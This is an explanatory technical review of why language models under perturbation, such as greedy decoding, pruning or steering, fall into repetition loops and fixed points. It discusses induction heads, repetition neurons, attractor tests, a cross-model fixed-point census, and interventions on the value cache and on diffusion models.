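# Why perturbed language models collapse into repetition, foreign scripts and other recurring failures

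## How a language model generates text, and what can disturb it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and other short strings from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A simple rule picks one, and the network runs again on the text with that token added to the end. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design that stacks a few dozen similar layers.

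A perturbation is any disturbance of a model's normal operation, whether deliberate or accidental. Examples include picking tokens by a crude rule, adding a vector to the numbers inside the network, deleting weights to save memory, and running the model on software with a bug. Although models have billions of parameters and vocabularies that often exceed a hundred thousand tokens, a few failures keep coming back. The model repeats itself, slips into another language or script, or emits garbled text, and inside the network a handful of values may grow far larger than the rest. To explain why these failures recur, we need to know how the model produces each token. We also need a test that distinguishes a state that attracts the model from one that merely occurs often, because the two look much the same.

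### One token's path through the network

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the". The network converts the last token, "the", into a vector using the embedding matrix, a table with one vector for each token. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) mainly uses Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model whose table has 151,936 rows of 896 numbers each. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model examined in *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025), each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

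The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a shared communication channel between the parts of the model. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a stray vector stays in the sum until a later layer adds something that cancels it.

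Each layer makes two additions. The first comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions. From the stream at each position the layer computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query at the current position $i$ is compared with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and the scores become weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

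Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The output is the sum of the values $v_j$, each multiplied by its weight $a_{ij}$. A layer runs many of these computations, called heads, in parallel. The weights of a head always sum to one, so the head must assign all of its weight even when no earlier token is useful. This is part of the background to attention sinks.

The second addition comes from the feed-forward layer, which uses only the vector at the current position. It multiplies that vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. The model normalises the input to both the attention and feed-forward layers. The common method, RMS normalisation, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries (plus a tiny constant) and then rescales each entry by a learned factor. Both layers therefore respond mostly to the direction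 of the stream and hardly to its length. Normalisation also makes one enormous entry shrink all the others.

After the last layer, the model normalises its activations once more and multiplies them by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The small Qwen model reuses its embedding matrix as the unembedding matrix.

The model then repeats this process for the next token. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the keys and values of "The cat sat on the" stay the same when a new token is added. Serving software therefore stores them in the KV cache and computes only the new position. This saves a lot of computation, but every later token depends on the cached values, even if they are wrong.

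### From scores to a choice

The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, with a temperature $T$ that sets how sharply they favour the leader:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measures how spread out the result is. It is near zero when one token takes almost everything. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 3, 2 and 0, the numbers come out like this:

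| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.547 | 0.332 | 0.122 | 1.37 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here the first in every row. Pure sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Truncation rules fall between the two and discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-p sampling keeps a token if the total probability of all more probable tokens is below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9 and temperature 1, it keeps the second token because the first has a probability of 0.705, and discards the third because the first two total 0.965. Min-p sampling instead keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most probable token's.

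Chen and Wang (2026) point out in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that truncation, which removes the tail of unlikely tokens, can also make a nearly certain choice certain. Under top-p with a threshold of 0.9, any token that reaches a probability of 0.9 becomes the only candidate. If the software applies a temperature of 0.7 first, an original probability of 0.823 is enough. Sampling without truncation, at any temperature above zero, always leaves some chance of choosing another token.

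### Where a disturbance can enter

The steps above offer five points of entry.

The decoding rule is the last step in the pipeline and the easiest to change. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding doesn't change the weights, or the logits for any given text. But it soon produces different text, which the model then has to continue.

A single input token can disrupt generation. Some vocabulary entries, called glitch tokens, hardly ever occurred in training, so the model never learned to use their embeddings. Ordinary tokens can also disrupt generation when their arrangement is unusual, for example when the marker at the start of the text is missing or there is an extra one.

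Researchers also change the activations directly. In steering, they add a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model runs, usually to strengthen or weaken some behaviour.

Compressing a model changes its weights. For example, engineers can prune a model by removing a share of its weights. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) reports that pruned reasoning models can fall into loops.

The last place a disturbance can enter is the cache and the serving software around it. A bug can give the model the wrong keys and values. Even correct software introduces small disturbances, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions, and that order can depend on which other requests share the batch. *Chaos in reason* (2026) cites earlier work in which these batch and rounding effects on graphics processors made outputs diverge.

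A disturbance can cause problems somewhere other than where it was introduced. Jones notes that a steering vector applied to the prompt also alters the keys and values that later layers compute for the prompt. The activation disturbance then becomes a cache disturbance, which affects later tokens that were not steered.

### A model with three tokens

A toy model can illustrate what "attracts" means. Its vocabulary is A, B and C, each token depends only on the one before it, and decoding is greedy. A is followed by B, B by C, and C by another C, so starting from A gives A B C C C and so on. Every starting token leads to C, which is a fixed point, meaning a state that maps to itself. If someone overwrites one of the Cs with an A, the next two tokens are B and C, so the disturbance is gone after two steps.

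If we change one entry so that the successor of C is A, the output from A still begins A B C, but then repeats that sequence without end. The paths into C are unchanged, but the output no longer comes to rest there.

In this toy example, where a path leads and whether it stays there depend on different entries of the table. The rows for A and B ensure that every path reaches C, and the row for C alone determines what happens next. A researcher who watched only the approach to C could not tell the two models apart.

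The cycle can also attract. With only three tokens, there is nothing outside the cycle to pull in. But if we add a fourth token, D, whose successor is A, a model pushed to D returns to the cycle at the next step and never goes back to D. Unlike the fixed point, the cycle doesn't correct shifts along it. If someone replaces a C with a B, the model is still on the cycle but stays out of step with where it would have been.

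Whether a token is an attractor depends on both the network and the decoding rule. Suppose C is followed by C with probability 0.95 and by A otherwise. Pure sampling then produces 19 further Cs on average before moving to A. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 excludes A, so the output stays at C permanently, even though the network is the same. Any claim about "the model's attractors" that omits how the tokens were chosen is therefore suspect.

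### Attraction across layers

Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define an attractor as a minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. Their tests for an attractor also work well for language models. The system should be found in or near a small set of states, it should return there after a push, and the same states should persist over time and across conditions. An output doesn't meet any of these tests just by being common. For example, the word "the" appears often in English text, but the text moves on to other words after it.

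One could apply these tests to two different things in a language model, the residual stream as it passes through the layers in a single forward pass, or the text as it grows token by token, with the model's output becoming its input.

There is fairly good evidence that small changes to a model's activations fade as they pass through its layers. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) took pairs of texts that differed only in the last token and gradually changed an early activation in GPT-2 Large from its value for one text to its value for the other. For some pairs, the output barely changed at first, then changed abruptly, then barely changed again. For other pairs, it changed steadily. The flat stretches were flatter when more layers separated the change from the measurement. Freezing the outputs of the feed-forward layers removed the flat stretches, while freezing attention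 had little effect. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) had already found similar flat regions, which became more sharply defined with training and model size.

Larger displacements give more mixed results. Fernando and Guitchounts moved the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to arbitrary points on a two-dimensional grid and tracked them through the later layers. Activations displaced at the middle layers returned close to their undisturbed path. Those displaced at the first layer often ended far from it, and those displaced near the last layer ended farther still. The experiment used only one input sentence and viewed the activations mostly in two of their 4,096 dimensions. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, tested four models with a finer probe.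 They found that activations from natural text lie in separate basins, which are regions that later layers compress, with stretched zones between them. Artificial activations behaved differently at first but came to resemble natural ones after more layers.

This protection depends on the direction of the push. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found across six models that a push along a meaningful direction, such as gender or language, disturbed later layers sooner than a push along a blend of two such directions. If that holds up, it would help explain why a steering vector disturbs later layers when random noise of the same size does not.

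There are two reasons to be cautious about the word "attractor" here. First, *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that after a vector is injected, the angle between the disturbed and undisturbed streams shrinks over later layers, but some of that could happen without any correction. The stream generally gets longer as layers add to it, so a push of constant size becomes a smaller share of it. Second, Khona and Fiete warn that a plain feedforward projection, with no loop, can also erase perturbations. A forward pass is such a projection, and it stops after a few dozen steps, each with different weights. "Basin" is a fair name for a region whose contents later layers pull together, but nothing in a single pass can stay there forever, as C does in the toy model.

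### Attraction in text

Feeding text back into the model creates a loop, but in ordinary generation the full state is everything written so far. Because that text only grows, strictly speaking no state ever recurs. Researchers get round this by simplifying the loop or by describing the text more coarsely. In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) inserted a wrong token into the normal output of three small Pythia models. The damage persisted in every trial because generation never goes back over a token.

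Jones studied a simplified loop that kept the prompt fixed and fed back only a single vector, the average of all token embeddings weighted by their next-token probabilities. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with a steering vector around 7 percent of the stream's typical length, the loop settled into repeating text at some settings and behaved chaotically at neighbouring ones. Using arithmetic that tracks rounding error, Jones proved that attracting cycles exist in the full network for selected settings. The chaotic loops were also more sensitive to very small changes. Changing the batch layout, which alters only the rounding, changed the text in 173 of 192 chaotic loops and in 7 of 192 periodic ones.

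Another simplification keeps real text but discards the history, so the model's input in each round is only the previous output. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a sentence repeatedly under greedy decoding. Given "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5-7B alternated indefinitely between "begin" and "start". Llama 3.1 8B moved away from the original sentence and then alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue", much as D leads into the cycle above. Sampling delayed such repeats or prevented them within 50 rounds. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found two-step cycles in paraphrasing, though mostly the text closely resembled that of two rounds earlier rather than matching it word for word. The cycles persisted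 when the experimenters switched prompts or even models between rounds, which is a demanding version of the push test.

The evidence is weaker for longer histories. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, let copies of the same model debate each other on 20 topics and found that each model's conversations ended in its own region of a space of text embeddings. This shows that conversations with different starting points converge, but it is weaker evidence about how they respond to disturbances. When two different models talked, each drew the other away from its usual endpoint. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, tested disturbances by inserting text into 30-step loops of GPT-4o-mini. With 400 inserted tokens, about 67 percent of runs finished in a different cluster from their undisturbed twins, but two undisturbed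 runs also differed about 35 percent of the time, from sampling alone. In loops that kept only the last 12,000 characters, only about 16 percent of runs moved to a new cluster and were still in it at the end.

A model's convergence on one token can depend partly on how the experiment is set up. Vera Zúñiga also arranged tokens in a ring and repeatedly replaced each one with a model's prediction from its neighbours. With the most likely token chosen each time, Pythia-410m converged on the newline character from 18 of 24 random starts, while GPT-2 medium reached 11 different endpoints. But placing one start-of-text token in front of the input, without changing the weights, cut the most common token's share of the ring from 74.4 to 24.1 percent, so the result was not due to Pythia alone. Vera Zúñiga recommends varying the set-up with the model held fixed, then the model with the set-up held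 fixed, to see which affects the result. By that test, the convergence was partly a property of the model, since ranking ten models by the most common token's share gave a broadly similar order across six versions of the ring.

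## Repetition loops under greedy decoding

A repetition loop, in which the model repeats the same tokens from some point on, is the easiest of these failures to produce. In a small model with undamaged weights, greedy decoding from half an ordinary sentence is usually enough to cause one.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) made the problem widely known in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They gave GPT-2 Large the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes and continued it with beam search, which tracks several likely continuations at once and returns the most probable one. Greedy decoding is beam search with a single candidate. With 32 candidates, the output began as a sentence about a scientific study and then repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. With 64 or more, the model stopped without writing anything. Sampling from the full distribution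 instead produced incoherent text about Bolivian cattle.

Holtzman and colleagues traced the incoherent text to the tail of the distribution, where tens of thousands of tokens are each unlikely but together probable enough to disrupt a passage. They proposed top-p sampling to cut off that tail. The loops have a different cause. People don't choose the most predictable word every time, and the probability GPT-2 assigned to human text varied a lot from one token to the next. Searching for the most probable text therefore produces text unlike human writing, and GPT-2 gives looping text a very high probability.

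### Each repeat makes the next more likely

Language models assign high probability to looping text because each token's probability depends on the text before it. When Holtzman and colleagues repeated a phrase in the context, its probability rose with every repetition. This held for most phrases they tried, long or short, and even for phrases made of random tokens.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) called this self-reinforcement in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They repeated whole sentences in the context and found that the probability of producing the sentence again rose steadily with the number of copies. It rose faster for sentences with a high initial probability, such as those from Wikipedia and books, and came close to its ceiling after a few copies. This matters for greedy decoding, which mostly produces sentences with a high initial probability.

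For example, suppose a model has just finished a sentence, and the most probable way to start a new one has a probability of 0.3, while starting the same sentence again has 0.2. Greedy decoding starts the new sentence. But if an earlier repeat had raised the 0.2 to 0.4, greedy decoding would write the same sentence again, which would raise that probability further. Repetition only has to become the most probable option briefly for the loop to start. Greedy decoding then leaves the loop only if a different token becomes more probable than the next token of the repeated sentence, whose lead grows with every repeat.

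A repetition loop starts when the model's own output supplies the first copies of a line. Predicting another copy is arguably sensible. When a document has contained the same line three times in a row, as a song or a web page menu might, a fourth copy is a good guess.

### Heads and neurons that copy

Part of this copying comes from induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. If a text mentions "Professor Quill" and later reaches "Professor" again, an induction head attends to "Quill" and raises its logit. These heads help a model pick up a name, a format or a task from its prompt, which is called in-context learning. In a loop, each token has appeared before, followed by the same token each time, so these heads promote the loop's next token at every step.

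In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested how much Llama 3.1 8B depends on induction heads. To find the heads, they fed in sequences of 50 random tokens, repeated each sequence four times, and measured how much attention every head gave to earlier copies of the token that should come next. They also looked for repetition neurons, individual feed-forward units that become more active once a text starts to loop. In 1,000 looping texts, they compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before the loop began with that over the 30 tokens after. Hiraoka and Inui had introduced this method in *Repetition Neurons*, where they found that these neurons fire more strongly as repetition continues.

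One set of experiments tested whether the model could recognise patterns, such as the alternation in "XHXH", after ten worked examples. Across five tasks, switching off 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers lowered the share of patterns the model recognised by 38 to 68 percentage points. Switching off the top 3 percent of induction heads, 31 of 1,024, lowered it by 53 to 77 points. Switching off both groups cut recognition by more than 90 percent in three of the five tasks. Doan and colleagues propose a cascade in which induction heads detect the repeated structure and then activate the repetition neurons, which enforce the repeated output. The results are consistent with a cascade, but also with two groups that contribute separately, because switching off either group alone did not remove the ability completely.

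The researchers then took 100 greedily decoded texts that looped and switched off the same parts of the model at the point where each loop began. Switching off the top 3 percent of induction heads sharply reduced repetition, but switching off more brought some of it back, and switching off random heads also reduced it a little. Switching off the late repetition neurons cut repetition by up to 40 percent. Both interventions badly damaged in-context learning, as the pattern tasks had shown. Repetition neurons in the middle layers were a better target, because switching them off reduced loops and lowered pattern recognition by at most 7 points. Loops and useful copying seem to share many of the same components, but not all.

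Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, reached a similar view using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into a sum of a few interpretable directions called features. They amplified features one at a time in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and labelled a feature a repetition feature if the resulting text was repetitive enough, so amplifying a repetition feature causes repetition by definition. Pushing activations too hard can also cause repetition by itself, although amplifying other features by the same factor did not. Switching the repetition features off reduced repetition, which is better evidence that they contribute to it. These features lay mainly in the middle and final layers, roughly where Doan and colleagues found that repetition neurons matter.

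### Entering a loop and staying in it

Copying explains how a loop strengthens, but not how the model enters it. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) treat entering a loop and staying in it as separate quantities. They had Llama models, before and after pruning, continue the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages for 200 tokens. They counted a text as looping when copies of one short phrase made up more than a set share of it (30 percent in their main experiments).

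| Model | Looping texts, top-p sampling at 0.9 | Looping texts, greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 5.9% | 26.6% |
| Pruned within layers | 12.4% | 63.1% |
| Whole layers removed | 15.4% | 63.7% |

The pruned models had already received further training to repair the damage. Such models can score well on standard accuracy tests and still loop.

To describe what happens, Lee and colleagues write $\mathcal{L}$ for the set of contexts inside a loop. The entry risk $R_T$ is the probability that generation reaches $\mathcal{L}$ within $T$ tokens. For a context $c$ in the loop, the persistence $\rho(c)$ is the probability that the next context is in the loop too, and $\bar\rho$ is its highest value. If a text must spend $\ell$ steps in a row inside the loop to count as repetitive, then

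$$P(\text{repetitive text}) \le R_T \cdot \bar\rho^{\,\ell}$$

Entry risk appears once, while persistence is raised to a power. With $\ell = 50$, a persistence of 0.99 gives a factor of about 0.61, and a persistence of 0.95 gives about 0.08. A small extra chance of leaving at each step therefore prevents most long loops. (Strictly, the bound covers a single stay. A text that leaves the loop and comes back gets another chance to stay.)

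Under top-p sampling, persistence depends only on tokens that survive the cut. Let $a(c)$ be the total probability of the surviving tokens that continue the loop, and let $e(c)$, the escape mass, be the total for the surviving tokens that leave it. Then

$$\rho(c) = \frac{a(c)}{a(c)+e(c)}$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.9, the loop's next token has a probability of 0.85, and a token that would end the loop has 0.06. Both remain candidates, and persistence is 0.85/0.91, or about 0.93. If self-reinforcement then raises the loop token's probability to 0.9, it becomes the only candidate and persistence rises to 1. Greedy decoding always allows only one candidate, so persistence is 1 whenever that candidate continues the loop, no matter how much probability the alternatives have.

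Lee and colleagues also tested whether a small change could prevent a loop. At the start of each loop in the unpruned model, they replaced two tokens, choosing from the model's top two candidates, and let the model continue. The share of looping texts fell from 5.9 to 0.7 percent under sampling and from 26.6 to 10.8 percent under greedy decoding. The sampling result is hard to interpret because drawing the continuation again, without replacing any tokens, would also have avoided some loops. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so the reduction there, about three loops in five, came from the replaced tokens. The other two in five still looped after the change, so a single narrow path into repetition can't explain them.

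According to Lee and colleagues, pruning makes a model more likely to enter a loop and less likely to leave it. A pruned model puts more probability on tokens that the original model considered very unlikely, and these can lead into a loop. It also strongly favours one continuation where the original model rated several good ones almost equally, which removes ways out of the loop. To reduce looping, they trained pruned models on pairs of continuations that split where a loop began, one looping and one not, and gave more weight to tokens on which the original model was confident. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods together cut the share of looping texts from 7.3 to 0.57 percent. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose slightly, from 21.7 to 23.1. Pruned reasoning models also loop, but their long outputs bring further complications.

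### The same loop from different prompts

If copying alone caused every loop, identical loops should look alike inside the model. Mahaut and Franzon (2025) tested whether they do in *Repetitions are not all alike*. They used Pythia, a family of open models of many sizes, all trained on The Pile, a large public text collection. They took 16,000 sentences from The Pile, cut each to its first 50 characters and had Pythia-1.4B continue it by greedy decoding for up to 300 tokens.

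The output fell into a loop of more than one token in 82 percent of cases. On a smaller set of 1,000 sentences, the rate was 98.9 percent for Pythia-70M and 83.1 percent for Pythia-6.9B. The largest model did no better than the middle one. The repeated phrase averaged about 25 tokens, except in the smallest model, where it was usually much shorter.

Mahaut and Franzon then built a second prompt for every loop, containing only the repeated phrase written out twice. The model continued the repetition every time. The researchers could therefore compare what the model did when it produced the same output from ordinary text and from a prompt that already contained a repetition to copy.

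After ordinary text, the model gave the phrase a high probability from the first cycle, with low entropy. After a copying prompt, the probability started much lower and climbed steeply around the second cycle. In later cycles, both cases had high probability and near-zero entropy. The experiment's design explains part of the early gap. After ordinary text, the phrase was by definition the model's top choice, so its probability was likely to be high. The copying prompt started with one copy of the phrase and nothing before it, and few phrases are probable without context. Still, the result shows that a looping model can give its next token a very high probability, which complicates the idea that repetition is a fallback for when no token is clearly the most probable.

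The attention heads also differed between the two kinds of prompt. For each head, Mahaut and Franzon trained a linear map from the head's output to vocabulary scores, then compared the score of the token that would continue the loop with that of the most likely token that would break it. Head 4 in layer 4 and head 9 in layer 9 favoured the loop after both kinds of prompt, but after ordinary text they reached full strength only at the second cycle, once the context held two copies to match. Head 12 in layer 8 favoured the loop only after ordinary text, and head 2 in layer 10 mainly after copying prompts.

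After ordinary text, many heads each gave the loop a little support and hardly any opposed it. After a copying prompt, a few heads provided most of the support while others opposed the loop, and this opposition grew with each cycle. The contrast was weaker in Pythia-70M, which relied on the same two heads in both cases.

The most likely explanation is that ordinary prediction can lead a model back to a phrase it has just written, and copying takes over once the phrase has appeared twice. Mahaut and Franzon did not switch off any attention heads, so their results show which heads were active but not which ones are necessary for the loop.

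When top-p sampling was used to try to break the loops, nearly all outputs still contained repetition at thresholds below 0.5. After ordinary text, the repeated phrase often differed from the one produced by greedy decoding, even when the prompt already contained several cycles. After a copying prompt with several cycles, the original phrase persisted at almost any threshold. Sampling can therefore replace one loop with another, and only counting the looping texts would not reveal this change.

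### Why one token and not another

None of this explains why a model ends up at one particular phrase or token. One explanation starts from the training data. In 2021 Fu and colleagues proposed that loops form around words with high inflow. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, describes inflow as a sum of probabilities over all the words that might come before:

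$$\text{inflow}(w) = \sum_{v} p(w \mid v)$$

Inflow differs from frequency. "Angeles" is a fairly common word in American news, but it follows "Los" and little else, so its inflow is low. "Said" can follow thousands of surnames, each of which adds to its inflow. Many words can lead to a high-inflow word, so the text may keep returning to it.

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, attribute loops more directly to repetition in the training data. They trained GPT-2 models on text with different levels of repetition and found that more repetitive text led to more repetitive output. Blocking attention to repeated words during training greatly reduced loops. This is the strongest evidence that repetitive training data causes loops, because they changed the training and measured the effect.

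Li and colleagues also tested the role of inflow, using an existing remedy that merges high-inflow word pairs into single units. Merging only the high-inflow pairs that were also repetitive worked as well as the full remedy, while merging an equal number of random high-inflow pairs did not. This suggests that inflow matters mainly because it overlaps with repetition.

The competing explanation is that the trained network's copying circuits cause the loops. The two explanations are partly compatible, since a network learns its circuits from data. For example, Hernandez and colleagues found in 2022 that repeated training data disproportionately damages induction heads. It is still unclear whether two networks trained on the same text can fail differently. Li and colleagues noted that they had not measured the effect of model architecture and size.

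### A census of 17 models

Vera Zúñiga took up that question by comparing 17 existing models. The procedure begins with two random tokens. The model supplies the most probable next token, the oldest token drops out, and the process repeats:

$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x \; p(x \mid x_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Because only two tokens remain at each step, a state can recur. Each model ran from 96 random starts. The fixed-point fraction is the share of those starts that ended at a fixed point, like C in the three-token model. Eight of the 17 models sent many starts to a single dominant fixed point. These eight models came from seven families with five training collections, so the behaviour is fairly common.

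The most informative comparison is between Pythia and GPT-Neo, two families of transformers that learned from The Pile.

| Model | Fixed-point fraction | Share of starts ending at the most common token | Most common token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.802 | 0.792 | newline |
| Pythia-160M | 0.432 | 0.432 | newline |
| Pythia-410M | 0.458 | 0.453 | newline |
| Pythia-1B | 0.365 | 0.406 | newline |
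| GPT-Neo-125M | 0.052 | 0.464 | "side" |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 0.000 | 0.536 | newline |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.036 | 0.594 | newline |

The larger GPT-Neo models went to a newline even more often than most of the Pythia models did. But the Pythia models then repeat the newline indefinitely, while the GPT-Neo models move on to other tokens. This difference is much like the one between the two versions of the three-token model, where only C's successor changed.

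Size can't explain the difference, because GPT-Neo-125M and Pythia-160M are close in size but have very different fixed-point fractions. The broad type of network can't explain it either, since both families are transformers. The models differ in tokenizer, optimiser and order of training data, among other things, and we can't determine from the census which of these matters.

Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training data determine where paths lead, and the network determines whether they stay there. The second claim has better support than the first. Other models trained on The Pile ended most often at "time", "first" or "The", so models trained on the same data did not always end at the same word.

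In a follow-up, *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) looked for fixed points across the whole vocabulary by giving models each token twice and recording the most probable third token. Of 3,471 common strings, Pythia-410M continued only eight with another copy. GPT-Neo-125M differed from Pythia-410M on whether another copy came next for 276 strings, so it must have at least 268 fixed points among them. Yet it hardly ever reached a fixed point from random starts. The number of fixed points is therefore a poor predictor of how often a model ends up in one, which depends on how many paths lead there.

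The follow-up also found that these fixed points are fragile. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, a crude form of compression, removed all eight of the fixed points listed for Pythia-410M.

A version of Pythia-410M trained on a copy of The Pile with near-duplicate documents removed had almost the same fixed-point fraction as the original model (0.427 against 0.458) and the same favourite token. This does not rule out an effect of repeated data, because the smaller collection ran out before training ended and the model read much of it a second time, which put some repetition back.

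The census also included inflow for the 13 models where it could be measured. In 12 of them, the favourite token was in the top tenth for inflow, but common tokens tend to have high inflow anyway. Compared with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, the favourite had a median inflow percentile of only 32, where chance would give 50. This counts against inflow as the explanation and fits Li and colleagues' experimental findings.

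### How far the census reaches

The census compares finished models without changing their training, so it can't overturn the experiments of Li and colleagues. Pythia was the only available family trained on The Pile that had a dominant fixed point, so the contrast depends on one family.

The bigger problem is the two-token window. When *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) widened the window from two tokens to 16, the fixed-point fraction fell to zero in four of six models and to at most 0.10 in a fifth model. Ordinary prompts are longer than 16 tokens. Mahaut and Franzon also excluded single-token loops, the only kind the fixed-point fraction counts. The two studies therefore measure almost separate things, and it is unclear whether a model with a high fixed-point fraction also loops more in normal use.

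Even with a two-token window, a short prompt can greatly change the result. Putting a nine-token chat template before the two tokens lowered one model's fraction from 0.948 to zero. A nine-token piece of a table of contents raised the fraction for Falcon3-1B-Base from 0.214 to 0.979 but lowered it for SmolLM-1.7B from 0.562 to zero. The effect remained when the starting pairs came from real text, so random starts don't explain it. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, didn't change the general pattern in the one matched pair of models tested.

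Vera Zúñiga tried several explanations for the direction of these shifts, including prompt length and whether the prompt was prose or markup, but each failed when the sample grew. For now, each fixed point in this census is specific to a model and prompt.

### Damping the value cache

With a longer context, the KV cache is the state that feeds the next step. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026) intervened on this cache in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*. They argue that a looping model is confined to a small part of the space it normally moves through, and that token probabilities alone don't reveal this.

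To measure the confinement, they recorded the model's full list of next-token log-probabilities at every step and treated each list as a point on a path through space. They then computed $C(\varepsilon)$, the fraction of pairs of points less than a distance $\varepsilon$ apart. If $C(\varepsilon)$ grows roughly like $\varepsilon^d$, then $d$ is the correlation dimension of the path. The dimension is lower when the path keeps returning to the same few places, and in their runs it fell when the text began to loop.

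The intervention looks for directions in the value cache that change slowly. For a direction $u$, they compute

$$\lambda(u) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma_\Delta u}{u^\top \Sigma u}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the cached value vectors and $\Sigma_\Delta$ is the covariance between each vector and the next. A value of $\lambda$ near 1 means that the cache barely changes along $u$ from one token to the next. In one run that collapsed, the largest $\lambda$ rose toward 1 in some layers while the second largest dropped toward zero, so that a single direction came to dominate. Du and Tanaka-Ishii shrank the cached values along any direction with $\lambda$ above 0.8 and left the keys alone.

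In one test, Qwen3-4B-Base continued an encyclopedia article about Heidegger for 1,000 tokens. At a temperature of 0.7, damping the slow directions raised the share of runs that avoided collapse from 8 to 56 percent. Damping random directions by the same amount did much less, which suggests that the benefit depends on which directions are damped.

In another test, they adjusted the temperature at every step to hold entropy constant. At 1 nat (about 1.4 bits), only 5 percent of ordinary runs avoided collapse, compared with 33 percent of runs with damping. Since the model collapsed even at fixed entropy, a gradual fall in entropy cannot be the whole cause.

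These findings call for caution because the main results come from one prompt and the runs used sampling rather than greedy decoding. Du and Tanaka-Ishii also defined collapse by correlation dimension rather than by counting loops directly, although loops became more frequent in ordinary runs as the dimension fell. Damping may work by weakening the copying described above, since induction heads copy from the values in the cache and shrinking those values could make the heads less effective. The experiment shows that the cache helps keep a model in a loop, but not whether it does so separately from copying.

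### Repetition without token-by-token generation

In all these cases, the model reads its own earlier tokens. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports repetition in models that generate text differently. A continuous diffusion model starts with random noise at every position of a passage and removes the noise from all positions together over a series of steps (64 in the main experiments). ELF, the main family studied, converts the result into tokens only at the end.

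ELF has another kind of feedback, called self-conditioning. At each step, the model estimates the clean passage and uses that estimate as an input to the next step. When Zhang and colleagues gradually increased this feedback and kept all other settings fixed, repetition rose. A separate model trained without self-conditioning produced almost no repetition.

They explain this with a local fixed point. If the surrounding conditions are held still, repeated steps bring the average estimate $u_k$ close to a resting value $u_\infty$. In their simplified model, the remaining distance splits into independent directions $v_i$, and each shrinks by its own factor $\mu_i$ at every step:

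$$u_k - u_\infty = \sum_i \mu_i^k \,\langle u_0 - u_\infty, v_i\rangle\, v_i$$

For example, if each step multiplies the distance to the fixed point by 0.9 along the slower direction and by 0.5 along the faster one, then after ten steps about 35 percent of the distance remains along the slower direction and only 0.1 percent along the faster one. The remaining distance soon lies almost entirely along the slower direction. In ELF, samples whose feedback lay further along the leading direction had more repetitive text.

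Zhang and colleagues then estimated a repetition direction by comparing the feedback from repetitive samples with that from varied ones, and subtracted this direction at every step. In the smallest ELF model, the average share of four-word sequences that had already appeared in the same text fell from 7.28 to 4.48 percent, while grammar scores hardly changed. The same direction reduced repetition in the two larger models.

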